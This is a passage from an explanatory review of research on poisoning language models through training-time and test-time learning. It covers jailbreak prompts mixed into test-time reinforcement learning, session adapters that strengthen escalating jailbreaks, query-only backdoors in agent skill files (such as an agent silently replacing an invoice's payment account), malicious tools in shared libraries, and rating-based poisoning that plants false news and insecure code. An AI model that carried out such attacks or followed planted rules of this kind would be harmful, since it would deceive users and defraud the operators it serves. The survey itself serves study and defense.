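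However, Llama and OLMo, another family of open models, improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers still disagree about what caused the gains. Shao and colleagues thought that clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

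The model may also have seen the test before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. If so, these experiments are better evidence of what Qwen had already learned than of how well training resists bad rewards.

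The text of the prompts affects training even when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random text. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem to the strings changed the outcome greatly. An attacker who can choose only the prompts can therefore influence what training reinforces.

### Why random noise is a poor guide to an attack

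Wilson and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. They flipped a share of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalized long right answers and rewarded short wrong ones. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the correct one. On this measure, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one.

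| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error. Random flips left the direction intact at every rate, but the rule reversed it at 30 percent. The ordinary errors of majority voting behaved like random flips because wrong votes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions. Voting still improved accuracy less than correct rewards did. After 20 updates on a larger Qwen model, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with votes and to 84.5 percent with correct rewards.

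The difference between random and systematic errors comes from how the contributions of individual questions add up. Suppose a batch has B questions and a share ε of them have wrong labels. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, and let ρg be the average alignment between correct contributions. If the two kinds of contribution are equally large, the ratio of the combined sideways push from the errors to the correct update is

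R = √[ε(1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρg)].

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels and ρg is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated, their sideways push is about 5 percent of the correct update. If they all point the same way, it is about 35 percent, which turns the update by 19 degrees. With 500 wrong labels in 10,000 questions, the push from unrelated errors falls to less than 2 percent, but the push from aligned errors stays at 35 percent. A larger batch averages out accidental errors but does not protect against coordinated ones if their share stays the same. The 35 percent is a worst case, since an attacker's prompts would not all push in exactly the same direction. Wilson and colleagues did not measure prompts written for an attack.

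Theory about a more powerful attacker also shows how much an attacker can achieve by choosing which rewards to falsify. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can edit rewards directly and wants the learner to adopt a target behavior. In some environments, the attacker can make every alternative look worse without changing the rewards for the target behavior. As the learner tries the alternatives less often, fewer rewards need to be falsified, and the amount of editing per round falls toward zero. In other environments, the attacker has to keep editing rewards for as long as training continues. The proof covers a simplified class of decision problems with linear rewards, and it does not establish which kind of environment a language model most resembles.

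## Harmful prompts mixed into test-time reinforcement learning

Khattar and colleagues tested test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) with an attacker who supplies some of the prompts. When they mixed jailbreak prompts into a set of mathematics problems, most models refused harmful requests more often after training. The models also did worse at mathematics than models trained on the problems alone. Compliance with harmful requests rose more often when a single prompt combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem.

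The experiments used five small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The math problems came from AMC, a set of about 83 competition problems. The mixed data added about 50 injected prompts, equal to 60 percent of the number of problems and 37.5 percent of the combined set. Training changed only an adapter and included no penalty for drifting from the original model. Runs on math alone lasted 250 steps of eight prompts each. Runs with injected prompts lasted 350 steps, to give the model a similar amount of practice on the problems. In the longer runs, each prompt came up about 20 times.

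### Plain injection mostly increased refusals

The jailbreak prompts came from three collections. JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak are general, and the third, Llama artifacts, contains prompts tuned to defeat Llama-3-8B. After training on prompts from one collection, each model answered other prompts from the same collection, and a separate safety model, LlamaGuard 3, classified the responses as harmful or not. The table gives the ASR before and after training.

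| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

The ASR fell in 13 of the 15 runs and rose in only one. Training on mathematics alone changed the ASR by 3 points or less in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest exception was Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, where mathematics alone reduced the ASR from 35 to 5 percent. The ASR fell less with injected prompts, so that fall can't be attributed to the injection.

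Small changes in the table mean little because the starting scores vary between measurements. Untrained Llama-1B scored 0 percent on the Llama artifacts in one set of measurements and 18 percent in another. This variation is much too small to explain Qwen-0.5B's drop from 74 percent to zero.

Khattar and colleagues attribute the increase in refusals to the rule that extracts the final answer. Their program took the last token of each response, roughly its last word, as its answer. This works for a mathematics solution that ends in a number. But refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 rollouts comply with a harmful request and 17 refuse. If all the refusals end in the same word and fewer than 17 of the harmful responses share any one ending, refusal wins the vote with about a quarter of the rollouts.

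Other work supports the idea that refusals are unusually uniform. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of four models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. All four had lower entropy, meaning higher confidence in their wording, when they refused than when they complied. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. Shen and colleagues then rewarded models for confidence on 15,000 unlabeled prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B's success rate against 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84 to 99 percent.

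### Does training amplify whatever is there?

Khattar and colleagues conclude more broadly that TTRL reinforces whichever behavior dominates on the injected prompts. Their results only partly support this. In three runs, the model initially complied with most of the harmful prompts. Compliance rose from 82 to 94 percent in one, barely changed in another and fell from 74 percent to zero in the third. The similarity of the responses to one another seems to matter at least as much as which behavior is more common at the start. The vote counts on the harmful prompts would test this, but the paper does not report them.

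Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) also found that the outcome depends on the behavior. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven methods, none of them TTRL, that reward a model for agreeing with itself. The methods generally increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, but more often reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training strengthens behavior that stays stable when the wording or sampling changes, and weakens behavior that doesn't.

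Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare behavior if the behavior earns more reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior that models showed at most 0.2 percent of the time. Ordinary training on clean data raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on prompts like those in training.

### The loss of mathematical accuracy

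Every model trained with injected prompts was less accurate on AMC than the same model trained without them, by 1.5 to 14.0 percentage points. The last column of the next table gives the lowest and highest results across the three jailbreak collections.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
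| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

The Qwen models still improved on their starting scores, but by less. The Llama models ended below their starting scores in eight of nine runs.

The smallest losses are uncertain. With about 83 problems, a loss of 1.5 points is little more than one problem, and the paper gives two scores, 14.0 and 11.0 percent, for Llama-8B trained on mathematics alone. The injected runs also included slightly less mathematics. If the program drew prompts evenly, 350 steps on the mixed data contained as many mathematics problems as about 219 steps on mathematics alone, not 250. This difference might account for a point or two, but not for Llama-8B's fall to zero.

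Besides the model that kept answering 0, Khattar and colleagues found in the training logs that Llama-8B began many of its solutions with nearly the same words, whatever the problem. The training apparently went wrong because the models learned a few stock phrases that won votes, then used them in mathematics too.

A model can also converge on a stock answer without an attacker. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that trained on majority votes until it answered 1 to almost every problem. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. Injected jailbreak prompts may therefore speed up a failure that majority voting is already prone to, by adding many prompts on which a stock phrase gets the most votes.

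A model can refuse more often without losing much accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, three of the models scored within 2.2 points of their untrained versions on MATH-500. Their method rewarded confidence instead of votes and penalized drift from the original model. Either difference could explain the better result.

### Harmless prompts increased harmful compliance

Khattar and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the jailbreaks with 50 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. This time the ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models. It rose from 4 to 20 percent in Llama-3B, from 9 to 22 in Llama-1B and from 27 to 38 in Qwen-0.5B, and by 2 or 3 points in the other two. Accuracy on AMC was again lower than after training on mathematics alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

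Their explanation is that the model is rewarded for following instructions and so becomes more willing to follow harmful ones too. This is plausible, since earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals. But this experiment rewarded responses whose last token matched the majority's, which is a poor measure of whether a model followed an open-ended instruction. Training on responses that contain no refusals may be enough to make refusals less likely, regardless of which responses are rewarded.

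Even training on mathematics may make models refuse fewer harmful requests if it lasts longer. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models with two methods that use no human-written answers. After 500 steps, the models refused about 70 to 75 percent of plainly harmful requests, down from 96 to 99 percent. One of the three was Llama-3.2-1B, whose ASR had hardly changed when Khattar and colleagues trained it on mathematics alone. Liu and colleagues used different methods and about eight times as many prompts.

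*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar decline, without any attack, in four models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves. One coding model refused 32.5 percent of risky programming requests before this training and 5.0 percent after it. An operator who sees refusals decline during self-training therefore can't assume that someone has poisoned the data, which could make a real attack harder to detect.

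### Prompts that combine a harmful request with a problem

Plain injection depends on harmful responses winning the vote. Khattar and colleagues designed another kind of prompt to avoid this dependence. Each one combines a harmful request and an AMC problem with an instruction to answer both. When a numerical answer wins the vote, training also reinforces any harmful text that came before it in the response.

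A rollout that refuses the entire prompt gives no number, so it cannot match the most common answer and earns no reward. Suppose 10 of 32 rollouts refuse and 22 answer both parts, with 14 of those agreeing on a number. By the advantage formula in the previous section, those 14 each get about 1.1 and the other 18 about −0.9. The 22 compliant rollouts average about 0.4 and the refusals −0.9, so training favors compliance even if the most common number is wrong. However, a rollout that declined the harmful request and still solved the problem could earn the full reward, so the attack depends on models either refusing both requests or answering both.

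The strongest result came from Llama-8B. Khattar and colleagues trained it on combined prompts built from the Llama artifacts and tested it on JailbreakV-28k, a set of jailbreaks it had almost always resisted. The attack success rate rose from about 1 to 45 percent, and the model's AMC accuracy fell to 3.3 percent. Because the change spread to a different set of jailbreaks, it could help other users of a shared model get harmful answers. Both Qwen models also became more compliant after training on combined prompts built from JailbreakV-28k.

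The attack was less successful in two further runs in the paper's appendix. When Llama-8B trained on combined prompts built from JailbreakV-28k, its ASR rose until about step 100 and then returned to its original level. Qwen-1.5B did not become more compliant when its prompts came from the Llama artifacts. Mathematics accuracy did not improve in either run.

Llama-8B's results suggest that the attack needs harmful requests the model already tends to answer. Before training, Llama-8B complied with 90 percent of the Llama artifacts but only 1 percent of the JailbreakV-28k prompts. Qwen-1.5B is an exception, because it complied with 82 percent of the Llama artifacts before training, yet the attack worked on it only with JailbreakV-28k. An attacker could not have predicted from these initial rates which prompts would work.

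### What would change on a real service

The attacker supplied all the training prompts in the combined runs and 37.5 percent of them in the plain runs, and even the lower share is unrealistically high for a busy service. Khattar and colleagues tried smaller shares of plain jailbreak prompts, from 5 percent upward, in preliminary tests with a different answer-extraction rule. In Qwen-1.5B, refusals increased with the share, but the trend was not consistent across models and collections.

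A later attack needed far fewer prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) also tied harmful requests to problems with checkable answers, and added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion weights gave harmful responses to between 60 and 76 percent of harmful requests that contained a particular trigger, up from 9 to 25 percent. They behaved much as usual without the trigger and kept their gains in mathematics, science and programming, so such an attack would be harder to notice than one that ruins the model's arithmetic. But Guo and colleagues selected their prompts by testing them on other models, and the training program had the correct answers. It is unknown whether 200 prompts would be enough when the model votes on the answers.

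Larger models are not necessarily safe. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) overcame the refusals of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters by training them briefly on text the attacker supplied. Their attacker had more control than a TTRL user does, because the training text included the opening words of the response.

Khattar and colleagues also left out safeguards that a careful operator would probably use. A penalty for drift might have reduced the loss of accuracy and the changes in refusals, although He and colleagues found that such a penalty only delays the collapse of majority-vote training. Liu and colleagues had more success by penalizing changes only to the internal features most responsible for refusals, which made up less than 2 percent of the total. Refusal rates stayed above 95 percent, and the models' abilities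 improved about as much as without the penalty.

The answer-extraction rule may matter most, because it determines which responses count as agreeing. In their preliminary tests, Khattar and colleagues gave every response without a number the same blank answer, and the shift toward refusals became stronger in some runs. They also tested a filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number, but combined prompts can get past it. If a service used another model to group free-form responses by meaning, harmful responses might win more often, because differently worded answers to the same request would count as agreeing.

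The ASR can mislead when training damages a model. It counts only harmful responses, so a model that has lapsed into stock phrases looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-1B's ASR on WildJailbreak was 1 percent after training on those prompts, but its mathematics accuracy had also fallen to 1.2 percent. Antonelli and colleagues found that safety judges also sometimes mistake gibberish with an agreeable opening for a harmful answer, which inflated the ASR by up to 13 points in their tests. No direct replication of Khattar and colleagues' experiments was known as of early December 2026. A useful replication would include larger models, smaller attacker shares and a check that each response makes sense.

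## Chat sessions that update the model on every query

The chat service that Feng and colleagues studied trains a temporary adapter on each query and keeps that adapter until the session ends. An attacker can therefore write the training text directly, whereas in TTRL an attacker's prompts affect the weights only through a vote among the model's own answers.

Chat sessions that update the model on every query are still a research design. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues noted that no provider offered a dedicated service for training a model during use. Compute is probably not the main obstacle. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights during a task, using at most 1.9 times the usual compute. The updates raised success rates by up to 5 percentage points on simulated household tasks and software repairs.

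### Why training on a question can improve the answer

It isn't obvious that learning to predict a question should help a model answer it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed the update rule that Feng and colleagues later used, and offered an explanation. Their rule lowers the model's perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

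P = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens in the query and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20.

Because the same weights produce the answer, a training step on the query x also changes the probability of an answer y. For a small step of size η,

change in log p(y | x) ≈ η (gₓ · g_y),

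where gₓ is the direction of weight change that most increases the log probability of the query, and g_y is the same for the answer. If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive and the answer becomes more likely. Hu and colleagues measured the product for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from specialist fields, paired with their correct answers. It was zero or positive in 98.75 percent of cases. Training on the questions alone improved scores on specialist knowledge by at least 20 percent.

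The formula also applies to answers that the developer trained the model not to give. A harmful request shares much of its subject and vocabulary with a compliant answer, so an update that makes the request more predictable may also make compliance more likely. Over a session, the effects of the updates roughly add up. But a refusal is also a response to the request and could become more likely in the same way, so it takes an experiment to find out which gains more probability.

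The update rule weights each query in proportion to its perplexity, so unfamiliar text counts more. Hu and colleagues skip queries with a perplexity below about 20. When Feng and colleagues applied that threshold, the service skipped at most 2 percent of the attacker's queries, and the success rates changed by no more than 4 points.

### The same queries with learning on and off

The attack adapts an existing jailbreak that begins with a harmless request and escalates in small steps. Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had a separate language model write a sequence of 12 queries for each. The service trains on the first 11 queries. The twelfth is the harmful request itself, which the service answers without training on it first.

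They fixed every sequence in advance, so the attacker could not react to the model's replies. This weakens the attack, but it let them send identical queries to a session with updates and one without. Another language model then rated the final answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful request, and a rating of 7 or more counted as a success. The table gives the success rate for a single answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and for the best of ten, which counts as a success if at least one of ten randomly sampled answers succeeds.

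| Model | Single answer, updates off → on | Best of ten, updates off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |
| Average gain | 13 points | 22.25 points |

With 100 requests per model, a gain of 10 points is only ten more requests, but the rate rose in all four models and on both measures. The relative increase was largest in the two models that had resisted the conversation best.

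Without updates, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 20 of the requests, and on those requests it did so in about seven of ten attempts. With updates, it gave at least one harmful answer to 51 requests, in about five of ten attempts on those requests. The model therefore still often refused many of the additional requests, but an attacker who can ask again needs only one success.

### Separating the weights from the conversation

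Updates also change the model's replies before the final request, and those replies remain in its context. A higher success rate could therefore come from the altered weights, more compliant earlier replies, or both.

In one control, the model answered the attack queries as before, but the service trained on other text after each answer. This text was harmless queries on the same topic, the harmful queries from a different attack, or ordinary instructions on unrelated topics. The table gives the best-of-ten success rates.

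| Text used for training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% |
| The attack queries | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% |
| Harmless, same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| Harmful, different topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% |
| Harmless, different topic | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% |

The replacements removed most of the gain, so the attack's success is not fully explained by the possibility that any training weakens a model's refusals. The text has to be both harmful and on the topic of the final request. Some of the gain remained in certain cases, such as the 10 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained from harmless queries on the same topic.

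For Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues also combined the weights from one session with the conversation from the other. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate for a single answer, then for the best of ten.

| Conversation before the final request | Original weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59%, 67% | 66%, 71% |
| From the session with updates | 60%, 80% | 73%, 85% |
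| None | 1%, 5% | 8%, 35% |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the adapted weights matter, because the model was given only the final request, without the earlier messages. The adapted weights still raised the best-of-ten rate from 5 to 35 percent.

In the full attack, however, much of the effect comes from the conversation. With its original weights, the model reached 80 percent after reading the conversation from the session with updates, compared with 67 percent after reading the other conversation. The updates apparently made the earlier replies more useful to the attacker, and those replies then made the final answer more likely.

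Shuffling the first 11 queries lowered success with and without updates, although updates still added 16 to 26 points to the best-of-ten rate. When the attacker sent the final request at all 12 turns, updates made almost no difference in three of the models but raised success on Llama-3.1-8B from 4 to 26 percent. Repeating the request gives the service the most relevant training text possible, but it probably also fills the conversation with refusals. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

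Updates did not help every kind of jailbreak. Feng and colleagues tried one that builds up a harmless analogy and introduces the harmful subject only in the last message. The service had nothing harmful to train on until then, and updates changed the best-of-ten rate by between −16 and +4 points. A third jailbreak asks seemingly innocent questions about people connected with the harmful subject, and updates changed its rate by at most 2.5 points.

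Without any updates, the analogy jailbreak reached a best-of-ten rate of 49 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 64 percent on Gemma-4-E4B. With updates, the escalating queries reached 51 and 43 percent, respectively. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer may therefore do just as well with a jailbreak that doesn't rely on updates. Session-level learning makes one family of jailbreaks considerably stronger, but these tests do not show that it raises the success rate of the best attack.

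### Little effect on other requests

Feng and colleagues also tested whether an adapter from one attack made the model more likely to comply with the harmful requests from the other 99. In Qwen3-8B, with no prior conversation, the single-answer success rate on those other requests was 2.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for the original weights and 8 percent on the attacker's own request. The poisoned adapter had mostly learned to comply with one request rather than to stop refusing in general.

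The attack therefore doesn't affect other users, because they never receive the adapter, and a single adapter would do little to them if they did. The result doesn't show whether the harm from many narrow attacks would accumulate if a provider merged adapters from many sessions into a shared model. A filter that checked each query flagged all 100 attack sequences before the final request, but a detector that looked for changes in the model's perplexity missed every successful attack.

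### When the service resets the weights after each answer

If a service keeps an adapter for a whole session, the attacker gets several updates. Antonelli and colleagues instead examined services that train the model just before it answers a request and restore the original weights right after. They tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests and varied what the attacker could supply for training. The averages below are best-of-ten success rates for training with adapters.

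| Text used for training | Access the attacker needs | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 4% |
| The request itself | Ordinary chat | 17% |
| Five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer | A way to submit training examples | 95% |
| The opening words of a compliant answer to the same request | A way to submit training examples | 93% |

The training text needed only the first 10 to 20 tokens of an agreeable reply, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. It did not have to contain any dangerous information.

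Training on the request alone had a much smaller and less consistent effect. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 16 percent after one training step but 2 percent after five. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, hardly changed. The test used plain requests, with no disguise or lead-up.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so their results can be roughly compared. Training on a single plain request raised the model's best-of-ten rate from 0 to at most 16 percent, while Feng and colleagues' 11 escalating queries raised it from 5 to 35 percent when the model saw no earlier conversation. The studies used different requests, judges and training settings, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to keeping the adapter, but it is consistent with updates building on one another over a session.

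Antonelli and colleagues repeated their tests through Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune models. Training on the request alone never succeeded. With attacker-written openings, the best-of-ten rate for a model with 120 billion weights reached 98 to 100 percent after ten steps, which cost less than two dollars. These results apply to fine-tuning customers, not to people who can only chat with the model.

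### Agents that save lessons and skills

An AI agent can also learn from its users without changing its weights, by keeping written notes on past tasks. After a batch of tasks, a language model reads the records of what the agent did and writes a general lesson or a longer set of instructions called a skill. The agent reads these notes when it starts similar tasks. Unlike a session adapter, a saved note remains after the conversation ends. If users share the notes, one person's queries can affect the agent's work for another.

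Two attacks from 2026 need only ordinary user access. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), the attacker wants the agent to take an extra action whenever a task contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In the paper's example, the agent edits invoices correctly but also replaces the payment account. The attacker cannot write to the skill file, so the attacker's queries have to produce a convincing record for the system to learn from.

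Each malicious query contains a real task and a set of examples in which the extra action is right when the trigger is present and wrong when it is absent. The query also asks the agent to state the rule before applying it. The attacker sends such queries for different tasks, mixed with normal queries, so that the rule looks like a generally useful procedure. The system that writes the skills then copies the rule into the skill file.

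Luo and colleagues tested this on question answering, document research and spreadsheet editing. They used harmless stand-ins for the extra action, such as writing a code into a cell. Each run had 40 task records, half with the trigger. A test task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly and took the extra action. The table gives average success rates for two skill-writing systems, with a large Qwen model running the agent.

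| What the attacker does | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the action with the trigger, without stating a rule | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| States the rule in the queries | 20.6% | 46.7% |
| Full attack | 45.6% | 51.1% |

Writing the rule directly into a skill file succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, so an attacker with only queries did almost as well as one who could edit the file. The agent correctly completed only about half of the triggered tasks, so it took the extra action on nearly all the tasks it could do. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, success rose to about 70 percent on both systems.

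In further tests on SkillOpt, the attack succeeded 39.4 percent of the time when only 5 of the 40 records in a batch were malicious. Five later rounds of learning from harmless tasks did not remove the rule, and success stayed between 42 and 47 percent.

Whether the attack reaches other people depends on how the operator organizes the skills. Luo and colleagues list SkillOpt and Trace2Skill among the systems that maintain skills for each user. To attack someone on one of these systems, an outsider would first have to get into the victim's account. Luo and colleagues also name two systems that pool experience across users, but did not test the attack on them. The victim's task also has to contain the trigger, so the attacker would need to choose a trigger that appears in normal work.

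In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) designed an attack without a trigger. The attacker submits unusual cases in which an odd method happens to be right, each with a warning of disaster if the agent does anything else. One set of cases describes travel bookings that ended in a hurricane or a blizzard because nobody had checked the forecast. The attacker never states a general rule, but while reflecting on these cases the agent writes one that requires it to check the weather before every booking. It later does so for a flight to an indoor business meeting.

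Ten such cases cut the accuracy of an agent running GPT-4o from 91 to 40 percent on school mathematics and from 87 to 43 percent on medical exam questions. In both subjects, the agent did far better with no memory. In a test of tool use, the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9, which costs the operator money even when the result is correct. Without the warnings, the attack affected 10 to 18 percent of test questions, compared with 52 to 72 percent for the complete version.

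The damage persisted after 50 harmless queries. But the attack works only if malicious cases dominate the batch that the agent reflects on. When Wang and colleagues mixed in ordinary cases, a small share of malicious ones had little effect. A busy service that draws its lessons from many users at once would therefore be harder to attack this way than an agent that reflects on one person's recent conversations. Having several agents debate a lesson before saving it reduced the share of affected mathematics questions from 59 to 29 percent.

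Attackers with more access can get more reliable results. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who also sets the reference answers for the poisoned tasks, knows how the skill-writing system works and can test the attack on a copy of it. Adding 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 ordinary ones succeeded 79.6 percent of the time on average and left accuracy on normal tasks almost unchanged. In the same tests, Luo and colleagues' method averaged 37.6 percent, with results from 0 to 97.3 percent depending on the system and the task. An ordinary user might therefore succeed almost every time against one agent and fail against another, without being able to predict which.

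In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that requires permission to publish in a library of tools shared by coding agents. They planted eight malicious tools among 232 harmless ones. The agents used the library for examples when writing new tools, and on 20 to 42 percent of tasks they copied the malicious code into the new tools. Deleting the eight originals did not always stop the spread, because the copies stayed in the library. With one Qwen model, 68 percent of tasks still produced a new malicious tool five rounds later. A fixed instruction that discouraged such copying reduced the rate to 6.7 percent or less.

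## Poisoning through upvotes and downvotes

Preference tuning changes a model that many people share, so one person's ratings can affect the answers everyone else gets. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues tested whether a user who could only chat with a model and upvote or downvote its responses could teach it something false.

The attack uses the kind of prompt described earlier for the wag, an imaginary animal. The model repeats one of two sentences at random, and the attacker upvotes the false one and downvotes the ordinary one. In one training example, one sentence described the wag as an African jungle animal and the other described Wag as a dog-walking app.

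The attack works if the trained model repeats the false sentence when another user asks a plain question about the subject. In a stronger version, the attacker ends the prompt with a question other people are likely to ask, such as "What is a wag?", so that training links the false sentence to that question.

### Why an even choice teaches the most

Hilel and colleagues trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons between two responses. The training program minimizes the average, over all rated responses, of

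1 − σ(fβ[r(x, y) − z(x)]), with r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

- x, y and f are again the prompt, the response and the rating of +1 or −1.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. If training has made the response more likely, r is positive.
- z(x) measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy across all its possible responses to x.
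- β sets the balance between fitting the ratings and staying close to the frozen copy. Its value here was 0.1.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training lowers this quantity by raising r for upvoted responses and reducing it for downvoted ones. How much it can raise r depends on how likely the response already was.

Suppose the model chooses between only two sentences and picks the false one with probability p. An upvote then strengthens its preference for the false sentence in proportion to 1 − p. The effect is small when p is 99 percent and large when p is 1 percent, but at 1 percent the false sentence rarely appears for the attacker to upvote. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent, and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 percent. Downvoting the other sentence whenever it appears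 adds the same amount again.

An attacker therefore gets the most from each attempt when the model is as likely to produce the target sentence as not. If attempts are easy to make but too many ratings would look suspicious, a rarer sentence is better because each upvote changes the model more. If the model produces the sentence 1 percent of the time, the attacker needs about 100 attempts for each upvote.

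Models follow the instruction to choose at random fairly well. On a conference poster, Hilel and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B gave the false sentence 68 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5 47 percent and GPT-5 43 percent. At all three rates, the average push is at least 87 percent of its maximum. The GPT-5 result shows that a commercial model will produce the responses the attacker needs, but not that training on the ratings would change the model.

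### Forced-choice and free-text results

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. The standard training set had 2,000 rated responses, 10 percent of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, the collection of ordinary instructions that Khattar and colleagues also used.

In the forced-choice test, each question came with a false answer and an ordinary one, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the false answer a higher probability. In the free-text test, the model wrote its own answer. The free-text figures for the animals and the news come from the poster, which describes them as results from training on a large volume of data.

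| What the attacker planted | Forced choice, before → after | Free text, after |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% → 65% | 11% |
| False financial news | 34% → about 81% | 8% |
| Insecure code | 0–3% → 53% | 60% |

The forced-choice result for the invented animals was 51 percent when the attacker left the expected question out of the prompt. The news attack used four false headlines, including one that reported a sudden 9 percent fall in the S&P 500. The starting score for news was high because the small model was weak and already preferred the false headline about a third of the time. In the code attack, the model learned to turn off the check that a program is connected to a cryptocurrency exchange's genuine server, which would let someone intercept the connection. The forced-choice result for code required a larger campaign, with 40 percent of 5,000 examples poisoned.

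Forced-choice tests overstate how often another user would see the false answer. Suppose the model gives the ordinary answer a probability of one in a million and the false one a probability of one in ten million. If training multiplies the false answer's probability by 20, the model will pick it in a forced choice but still almost never write it in free text. This fits the results for invented facts, where the highest free-text rate Hilel and colleagues report is 16 percent, with 5,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000.

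How free text was scored may explain a little of the gap. GPT-4o gave each answer one score for repeating the planted claim and another for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The first score made up 70 percent of the total, and an answer needed a total of at least 0.4 out of 1 to count as poisoned. Subtle influence alone could add at most 0.3, so an answer that was slanted but didn't repeat the claim did not count.

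The two tests also used different training settings, which may explain some of the difference between the columns. For free text, Hilel and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of one, at a fifth of the learning rate, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse.

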